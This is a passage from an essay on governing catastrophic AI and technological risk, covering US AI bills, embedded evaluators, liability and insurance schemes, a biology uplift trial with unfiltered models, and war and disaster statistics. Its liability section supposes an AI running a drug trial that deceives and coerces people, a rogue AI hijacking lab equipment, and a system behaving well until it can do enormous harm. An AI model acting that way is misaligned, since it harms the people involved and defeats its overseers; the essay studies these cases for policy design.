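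Members of Congress have made three proposals that would go further. *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on four other points.

- Approval before release: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before it released an advanced model. This puts the burden on the company to show that the model is safe enough. If a regulator has only the power to block, it must find the danger itself and act in time.
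- Evaluators on site: the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would not need an invitation.
- Liability: the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions that nobody intended.
- Safety standards: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set any federal standards that bind developers, although its regulator could still block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

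None of these is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the prospects for regulation, but President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

### Would the inspectors be any good?

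Inspectors may come to share the outlook of the people they inspect, which political scientists call regulatory capture. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR was never independent. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses money from these companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot. Some of its funding also comes indirectly from a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can ask METR to leave.

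METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed, including the view that the company's models may have crossed a warning threshold. It also disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which should help with the shortage of staff, but its access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks, but banks have no power to remove those examiners.

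Even those examiners miss things. One regulator had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. Inspectors need legal authority to enter a company and enough expertise to understand what they find there.

Governments could hire their own experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that agencies develop enough expertise to judge claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies' assurances. Britain's AI Security Institute already has technical staff who test frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The company let the institute test a later model before release, but an inspectorate should not need a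 company's permission to test its models.

Government experts can have conflicts of interest too. In its letter, the science committee also asked why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a senior job at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. A law could require people to wait before they move between a regulator and the companies it regulates. That would reduce the conflict but also discourage some of the few people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them.

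Letting in more inspectors also creates a security risk. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and they later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds a company's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them from, the kind of side effect Perrow expected from extra safety devices. Inspectors reduce that danger when they work on the company's own premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, but this makes them more dependent on the company.

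Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence. AI companies could pay a compulsory fee to a public body, which would choose the evaluators. Nuclear plants in the United States already pay fees that largely fund their federal regulator, and they don't choose their inspectors.

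## The case for making those who create the risk pay: liability and insurance

Supporters of liability and insurance want companies that create a danger to pay for the harm it causes, which would give them a reason to look for safeguards themselves. A firm that expected to pay for all the damage it might do would buy any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented. Officials would not have to identify those safeguards in advance, as they must when they write rules for inspectors to enforce.

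### Where customers already pay for safety

Airlines come fairly close to this. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he had a free hand. He answered that passengers would be very slightly safer in rear-facing seats, but that airlines won't install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen even counts the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence that the incentives work, since the scandal cost the company billions of dollars. (It also took two crashes and 346 deaths, and aviation has strict regulators, so the market cannot take all the credit.)

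AI companies feel the same pressure. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users soon taught it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that suppress such behaviour. He calls the result market-supplied safety, which does little about harm that appears slowly or falls on outsiders.

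Nielsen thinks many harms from very advanced AI may stay hidden in the models for years and may result from the progress of a whole field rather than the act of one firm. A company that designs drugs with AI will take credit for the cures, but he doubts that it will accept responsibility if a stranger uses the same know-how to design a deadly protein. This also complicates liability, because a victim has to sue a particular person or company.

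In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of accidents. Trout separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Developers already spend money to stop their chatbots from inventing facts, because doing so wins customers. They have less reason to prevent a blackout in a distant city, because hardly anyone chooses a chatbot on that basis. The case for liability is therefore strongest for rare, very large harms to people who never bought the product.

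### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue over most wrongs other than broken contracts. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, is a leading advocate of using it against catastrophic AI risk, but he thinks the usual test, negligence, is too weak. It requires the victim to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil compared an AI developer to a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done. A court would likewise ask whether the developer had skipped some standard precaution, not whether it should have built the model at all. If nobody yet knows how to make such a model safe, the victim has no missing precaution to point to. American product liability law often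 presents the same obstacle, because a plaintiff who blames a product's design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives as examples a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand and a blaster whose dynamite showers you with rubble. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon activities that put others at serious risk however careful everyone is. Weil wants courts to treat training and releasing powerful, unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous too.

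The difference between negligence and strict liability matters most when the safest choice is to wait. A developer might earn an extra $30 million by releasing a model now instead of in six months, when better tests will be available. Even with every standard precaution, the early release would cause $100 million of expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, the developer would release the model because it would owe nothing for that harm, while under strict liability it would wait because the expected damages exceed the extra profit.

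Weil thinks courts could make this change without departing far from existing law, but he doesn't expect them to do it unprompted. A legislature could make the change instead, as the SAFE AI draft in Congress would.

Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, explains why a similar tax would not suit AI, though it might look simpler than liability. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of equal size can differ enormously in how dangerous they are. A tax on size would therefore charge careful and careless developers alike.

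Regulation can fall behind the technology it governs, which Lawfare calls the pacing problem. For example, a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size may soon miss smaller models that are just as dangerous. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies to three scholars who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He argues that a court has to know only how big a risk is, while a regulator also has to know what to do about it. He doesn't object to regulation as long as it leaves people free to sue.

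### Firms that cannot pay for what they could do

Strict liability still fails when a firm could cause more damage than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

A firm worth $50 billion that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm creates an expected harm of $1 billion a year. But the firm cannot pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is a ten-thousandth of $50 billion, or $5 million a year. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million a year, but the firm's expected loss by only $2.5 million, so the firm would turn it down.

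A richer firm has more to lose, and in this example the safeguard pays for itself once the firm is worth $2 trillion. A firm worth $1 trillion would still turn it down, because the safeguard would be worth only $50 million to it. Some technology companies are worth more than $2 trillion, but that is the market value of their shares rather than cash, and a disaster of this kind would wipe out much of it, leaving less to compensate the victims.

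In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil expects most of the harm from AI to come from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible, the worst of which would leave no courts and no one to sue.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe happens. He hopes that most dangerous systems will do some smaller harm first. A court could then make the company pay for the catastrophe it had risked as well as for the injuries it had caused. The extra payment would be punitive damages, which courts now use mainly to punish outrageous conduct.

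He gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The company that released the system can compensate these patients, but it could not have been sure that a system that would deceive and coerce people would do no more harm than this.

In the example of the $50 billion firm, suppose that smaller incidents of this kind happen once in 20 years. A charge of $20 billion on each would cost the firm an average of $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. The firm would then gain about $500 million a year from the safeguard and would gladly pay $100 million for it. (Strictly, the charge should be $19.9 billion, because the firm already expects to pay $5 million a year towards the catastrophe itself.)

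Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, here $1 billion a year.
- C_P is the victim's ordinary compensation.
- C_T is all the ordinary compensation that the company's conduct could be expected to require.
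- E_P measures how closely this kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, it equals 1. If they cut the risk by only a tenth, it is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of that measure over all the injuries that the company could compensate.

If an incident that happens once in 20 years causes $200 million of ordinary damage, C_T is $10 million a year. A patient's $1 million in ordinary compensation is a tenth of C_T. If the injury is of average relevance, the patient also receives a tenth of $1 billion, or $100 million. These extra payments total $20 billion across all the victims.

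The formula is meant to reward a company for making catastrophe less likely, not just for having fewer embarrassing incidents. The table shows how the charge should change with different safeguards.

| What the safeguard does | Years between incidents | Charge per incident | Average charge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20 | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Halves both risks | 40 | $20 billion | $500 million |
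| Halves only the risk of catastrophe | 20 | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Halves only the number of incidents | 40 | $40 billion | $1 billion |

A company that suppresses half its incidents without making the catastrophe less likely saves nothing on punitive damages if the court notices and doubles the charge per incident. If the court leaves the charge at $20 billion, the company saves $500 million a year. Readers raised this worry in the comments on Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), and he agreed it was real. Such a large charge would also give a company a strong reason to hide its near misses, although safety researchers want organisations to reward people for reporting them.

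The scheme depends on small incidents being correlated with large ones. A system that behaves perfectly until it can do enormous damage would give no warning, and a model whose first serious misuse caused a pandemic might not either. Weil told Filan that dangers without near misses would need other policies. He added that the small incidents don't have to happen for the scheme to work, because a company that expects to pay for them will already be trying to prevent them.

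The incidents also have to be common enough for the firm to afford the charge. If they happened once a century, the charge would have to be $100 billion, twice what the firm is worth.

Courts would also have to estimate the risk. If the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the right charge is $200 billion rather than $20 billion, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten. Weil would have each side call experts, and jurors would decide how large a reasonable person with the company's information would have thought the risk was before the release. He thinks juries can be wildly inconsistent as long as they are right on average, because a company responds to what it expects to pay.

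That defence does not hold when an award is larger than the firm can pay. If nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $200 billion, the average is the correct $20 billion. But a firm worth $50 billion can pay only that much of the largest award, so it expects to pay $5 billion per incident. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that leaves juries less discretion. It multiplies the damages once for each item that an incident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary and points out that jurors would still have to argue about whether, for example, a system was improving itself.

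American law is far from allowing this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The patient in the example would receive a hundred times the ordinary damages. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two leading scholars of law and economics, argued in the 1990s for dropping the malice requirement, but the courts didn't follow them. Weil expects the change to require legislation. A statute would also give companies advance notice, which might ease the constitutional problem.

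### Why require insurance?

Liability won't deter a company that doesn't believe in the danger, because it doesn't expect to pay. To address this, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as their models become more capable. A sceptical chief executive would then have to persuade an insurer, whose business depends on not underestimating risks, that the danger is small. Insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that couldn't pay the damages has no reason to insure against them.

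But insurance cannot close the whole gap. Weil told Filan that policies seem to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about a thousand deaths at the roughly $10 million American regulators use as the value of preventing one. Trout puts the limit at $20 billion for a company that combines several policies. If the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster is 1 in 10,000, $20 billion of cover adds an expected cost of only $2 million a year, and the safeguard would cut that by $1 million.

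Many developers could pay for a $20 billion disaster without an insurer. Trout expected the industry's main problem to be judgment-proofness, meaning that developers couldn't pay the damages they owed, and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. Trout's intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. In Trout's view, the bigger problems are that developers are racing for a market they expect to be vast, that many founders are overconfident, and that an accident at one company would damage every company's reputation.

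Developers also underinvest in safety research because competitors can copy it. If a technique costs $100 million to discover and each of five developers would gain $30 million from it, none of them will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $150 million. An insurer that covers all five could fund the research and recover the cost by paying fewer claims. The insurer also isn't competing to release a model first.

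But insurance can make people careless, since somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers fight it by making customers pay the first part of any loss, charging risky customers more, and refusing to cover those who won't take precautions. Requiring insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness.

Strict liability also gives a single insurer covering a whole industry more reason to prevent harm. Under negligence, courts tend to judge a company by the normal practice of its industry, so companies that met a low standard would not be liable. The insurer could therefore keep its claims down by keeping that standard from rising. Under strict liability, it can save money only by preventing harm or by disputing who caused it.

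### How a mandate could work

Trout contrasts a bad insurance mandate with a good one. The bad one applies to many companies and many kinds of harm, requires only about $100 million of cover, and lets insurers exclude any risk that worries them. Insurers would compete to sell cheap policies that cover small accidents and exclude catastrophes. Large companies would meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and has little reason to challenge it.

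A good insurance mandate applies only to the few developers at the frontier and names the catastrophes that a policy must cover, including biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. It requires at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating, and developers can't meet this requirement with a captive insurer, which is one they own themselves.

A single insurer would probably not sell a developer $2 billion of cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. The leading developers can afford that, but Trout expects the supply to run out somewhere above $500 million, so the cover would have to come from a pool. The developers could set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers,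 which returns any surplus to them and can borrow their engineers. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more and invest less in safety than a mutual.

A law can also channel liability, which means making one party liable for every claim, whoever else was involved. If a developer, a cloud provider and a software firm could all face claims for the same accident, each would want its own $2 billion policy, and together these would take up $6 billion of insurers' limited capacity. If only the developer could be liable, insurers could commit that $6 billion to a single policy.

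A cap limits what a liable company must pay, which makes premiums lower and more predictable, but it also removes the company's financial reason to prevent damage beyond the cap. Trout thinks this matters little if the cap is high, because a company already trying hard to avoid a $20 billion accident can't do much more to avoid a $200 billion one. That seems doubtful for AI, because the precautions against a power grid failure may have little in common with those against an engineered pandemic.

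Above the cap, victims need another source of compensation, usually the state. If a disaster costs $30 billion, the developer's policy might pay the first $2 billion and an industry pool the next $10 billion, leaving $18 billion for taxpayers. If the government provides this backstop for free, it subsidizes risk-taking. Trout proposes that it charge developers a premium based on their risk, which would work like a tax on risk even for disasters that no insurer could cover.

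Under Benjamin Gil Friedman's scheme of shared residual liability, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes, frontier developers would jointly cover the damages that one of them couldn't pay, before taxpayers had to. Each firm's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. American banks pay for deposit insurance in a similar way. A developer with a fifth of the industry's measured risk would owe $3.6 billion of the remaining $18 billion, so it would have good reason to care what its competitors were doing. But a formula based on size would charge a large, careful developer more than a small, reckless one, the same objection that Weil makes to a tax.

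### Users, deployers and developers

Channelling liability to a single party is convenient for insurers, but it removes the incentive for everyone else in the chain to prevent accidents. Buterin would put liability as close as possible to the user, who decides what the AI does. Users who had to pay for accidents would prefer tools that keep checking what they want over systems that act alone. Buterin also fears that making developers liable would encourage them to keep their models secret and monitor their customers.

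Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is not too small to sue, so developers would still have to offer products customers could use without fear of ruin. He accepts that user liability isn't enough, and would also hold developers and deployers (companies that offer a model as a service) liable, because they have more money and considerable influence over a model's safety.

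More unusually, Buterin suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. If a rogue AI hacked a laboratory's machines in this way, the laboratory and the AI's developers would share liability for the damage. This would give every owner of dangerous equipment a reason to secure it, including owners who have never bought an AI product, though it may seem harsh on victims of hacking. None of these liability rules would restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster and which governments normally exempt from safety rules.

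According to Weil, most American states let a victim collect full damages from any one of several liable firms, which can then sue the others for their shares. The victim needs to find only one firm that can pay, and the others still have a reason to be careful.

Liability works less well when the firms are in different countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a patient can sue the local company, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is also liable. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, and even that small dispute raised questions about which court should hear the case and which country's law should apply.

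A catastrophe would raise the same questions for millions of victims at once. Countries value injuries differently, and some have weak courts and hardly any insurance market, so two people with identical injuries could receive very different sums. Tran considers pooled international funds as one remedy, but thinks countries competing over AI will struggle to agree on them. Taxpayers also have less reason to support such a fund than one for vaccine injuries, because a vaccination programme benefits the public more clearly than a private company's AI model does.

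### What an insurer does besides pay

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often something will go wrong and how much it will cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers could do this for AI agents. Records of past accidents are of limited use because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, a rate that would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. The paper's approach therefore relies heavily on testing the current system. Testers attack it to find out how bad a failure could be, and run it under normal conditions to find out how often it fails.

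Suppose a company's agents carry out 5 million tasks a year, one task in a million goes wrong, and the average failure costs $200,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. The insurer adds 20 per cent because the agents work in a risky sector with few safeguards, then multiplies by 1.5 because a single flaw could hit many customers at once. With a profit margin of 10 per cent, the annual premium comes to $2 million. If better safeguards halved the failure rate, the company would save $1 million a year in premiums, even before an accident had tested them.

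Insurers can also write safety standards and inspect customers to check that they meet them. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues want similar standards for AI agents, with repeated testing, because a customer's annual questionnaire soon goes out of date.

These methods don't help with disasters that have never happened. An insurer that looks only at history will put the yearly cost of AI catastrophes at zero. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The idea comes from an American terrorism exercise in which insurers estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta in a particular wind.

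If underwriters estimate that a scenario would happen once in 500 years and cost $50 billion, it adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. That figure may be badly wrong, but assuming zero would probably be worse. Spelling out every step of an alarming scenario can also reassure people, because it sometimes makes the scenario look much less likely. The method can't price a disaster that no one has imagined, and Trout finds that insurers have done worst with those.

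### What insurers cover now

Insurers were already carrying a lot of AI risk in July 2026, mostly without having priced it. Trout and colleagues report that most of it was in ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so an insurer may have to pay for accidents it never considered. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing AI agents that act on their own.

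Insurers have started to add exclusions for AI. Some also sell policies that cover AI risks explicitly, though the terms vary a good deal. Trout's earlier paper found that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business AI use, so a fault in one model could leave insurers with thousands of claims on the same day. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier. Under that exclusion, if a company's AI agent made an expensive mistake, somebody would have to work out whether the model or the company's own set-up was to blame, which is often impossible without good technical records.

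How a policy counts events can matter as much as its payout limit. If one flaw injures 50 customers, a policy with a limit of $5 million per event pays at most $5 million when the injuries count as one event, and perhaps far more when they count as 50. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the two plane strikes counted as one event or two. Few AI policies have settled whether a flaw shared by a thousand companies would count as one event or many.

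Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses explicit AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they shared data and agreed on standards. Many contributors to their report work for insurers and brokers, who would profit from that market. But Trout and colleagues don't expect ordinary policies to be enough for the largest risks, such as biological weapons or a loss of control over AI. For these, they suggest a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers, government backstops, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

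## Has the cost of failure really grown?

Treaties, inspectors, spare transformers and compulsory insurance all cost money, and they are easier to justify if the worst possible failure is getting worse. In a 2018 reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that it was. He had "yet to see anyone show a data series" in which guns, germs, aeroplanes or computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, the trend that people in the technology industry were warning about.

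He quoted two others who shared his doubts. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who studied catastrophic risk at Oxford, had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are in theory. The index rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as deadly per dollar as a Kalashnikov rifle, and heavy weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small groups do.

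### What one person can do

The harm that a few heads of state can cause has clearly grown. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites President Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. Earlier conquerors needed armies and many years to kill nearly as many people.

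But this power has not kept growing. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, compared with about 70,000 in 1986. Most of the biggest bombs have gone too, because accurate missiles can destroy the same targets with smaller warheads. Governments knew more physics in 2026 than in 1986 but had far fewer bombs, so greater technical skill doesn't automatically make the worst case worse. The decline may not last, because stockpiles available for use grew by about 130 warheads in a year. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes the count, estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

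Kelly's claim about private individuals is too strong. In 2015 a co-pilot flew a Germanwings airliner into a mountain and killed the other 149 people on board. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, or about 157 per hijacker. In 2003 a man used flammable liquid to set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. Apart from the train, everything he needed was available in ancient Rome. These are extreme cases rather than a series, but they don't suggest that the number of deaths per attacker is rising quickly.

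A proper series might not settle the matter either. Even if 1,000 people were able to cause a disaster, the line on Hanson's graph could stay flat for decades, as long as each was very unlikely to do so in any one year.

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test so far of what a private group can do with biology. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with members of the cult, some of them on death row. The cult had millions of dollars to spend, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Members brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of a yellow liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin. They sprayed large amounts of it from trucks near Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases, but nobody fell ill. One member fell into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned, but showed no other ill effects. The cult then tried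 anthrax, but had only a vaccine strain. Its leader concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Jean Pascal Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

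Bleek finds the story comforting because the cult would have faced several more obstacles if it had got past the first, but worrying because the cult was remarkably inept and another group might not be. A group that must clear four obstacles, with a one in four chance at each, will succeed on average once in 256 attempts. If something doubles its chance at each obstacle, it will succeed once in 16. Moderate help at each obstacle could therefore make success much more likely, and people worry that AI will provide it.

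Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The five tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. Those who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

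Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the three central tasks together was 1.3, so the benefit did not seem to multiply from step to step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

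The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants had a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

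The trial cannot show what later models do. The models it tested often got DNA sequences wrong. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such mistakes, and warn against treating their result as a worst case. A larger trial with the models of late 2026 would greatly reduce the reason to fear unskilled attackers if beginners still did no better than with a search engine, or greatly increase it if they did several times better.

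Even then, someone has to want to destroy civilisation. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the group of people willing to do so isn't fixed, and that totalitarian regimes and ideologies add to it. The danger from individuals could therefore grow or shrink even if technology doesn't change.

### Wars, and why the numbers settle so little

Wars are the largest disasters that people cause deliberately, and a few of them account for most of the deaths. The Second World War killed about 16.6 million people in battle, roughly 2,100 times the 7,900 killed in the median war between states since 1823.

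Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Among the larger ones, the chance that a war kills at least x people in battle is roughly proportional to x^(−0.53). Wars that pass a death toll ten times as high are therefore about 30 per cent as common, whatever the starting threshold. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which enormous events are rare but much less rare than most people would expect. If Americans' heights followed a similar pattern with the same average as today, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone who measured them in random order would often measure many tiny people in a row, and might wrongly conclude that there were no giants left.

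The relative peace since 1945 could be due to chance. Clauset counted wars that killed at least 26,625 people in battle, and found that one began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. When he simulated history with unchanging odds of war, there was a 62 per cent chance of a peace at least as long and as quiet. The pattern would have to last about a century beyond 2003 before it became convincing evidence of a real change. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years.

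Other researchers do see a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen modelled wars of all sizes, not mainly the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a shift towards smaller ones. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports some evidence that the risk of dying in battle fell from 1947. Mathematicians at the University of York dated the improvements to the 1830s and the past 30 years.

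Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure deaths as a number or as a share of the population. The battle deaths of the Second World War came to about 0.7 per cent of the people then alive, but the same number today would be 0.2 per cent. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to decline. That objection is fair if the question is whether states have become more peaceful. But a catastrophe is harm to a large share of humanity, so the share matters here, and a war now has to harm many more people than it once did to count as a catastrophe.

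According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the number of armed conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that very large wars get that way by escalating from year to year. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, but wars between states remain at risk of growing further. This is a reason to worry about the number of conflicts as well as the deaths. If each conflict between states had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a world war, going from two to eight would raise the total risk from 2 per cent to nearly 8.

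None of these statistics includes a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. They can show how often states fight and how far those wars have escalated, but not how bad the worst war would now be. People believe it would be worse than in 1900 because of nuclear arsenals. Another century of peace would be good evidence that war had become less likely, but only much smaller arsenals would show that the worst possible war had become less deadly.

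### Disasters that kill fewer people

Deaths from natural disasters, by contrast, have fallen. Our World in Data's *A century of global deaths from disasters* (2022) reports that droughts and floods often killed millions of people in a single year in the twentieth century, while all natural disasters together now kill 10,000 to 20,000 in most years. The table shows yearly averages from Gresser's *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century* (2023), and the last column divides them by his population figures.

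| Decade | Deaths per year | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 524,000 | 262 |
| 1970s | 99,000 | 25 |
| 2020s (first years) | 13,000 | 1.6 |

Natural disasters kill fewer people than they once did, although storms and earthquakes haven't become weaker. Our World in Data credits better food supplies, stronger defences and faster help. People's power over nature includes the power to protect themselves from it, and the claim that failures do more harm as technology advances is false for this large class of disasters, at least when harm is measured in lives lost.

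A single event can dominate these averages. The earthquake in Turkey and Syria in February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people, nearly four years' worth of deaths at the rate in the last row. The figures also leave out covid, which the World Health Organization estimates was linked to about 14.9 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. That was about 0.2 per cent of humanity, while the flu of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people out of fewer than two billion. The viruses were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either generation defended itself, but it does not support the idea that pandemics must get worse as travel gets faster.

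Gigafact's *Has the chance of dying from extreme weather significantly declined* reports that financial losses rose sevenfold over 50 years, while the number of recorded disasters rose fivefold. Some of this reflects better record-keeping and a much larger world economy. The rise in losses still fits the argument about dependence, in which the same storm destroys more because people have built more in its way. That argument would be weaker if losses stopped growing as a share of output.

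### Would a modern collapse be worse?

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, has compiled the lifespans of 300 states over the past 5,000 years. He argues that ordinary people often gained when a state fell, because most states were ways for a few people to take grain and labour from everybody else.

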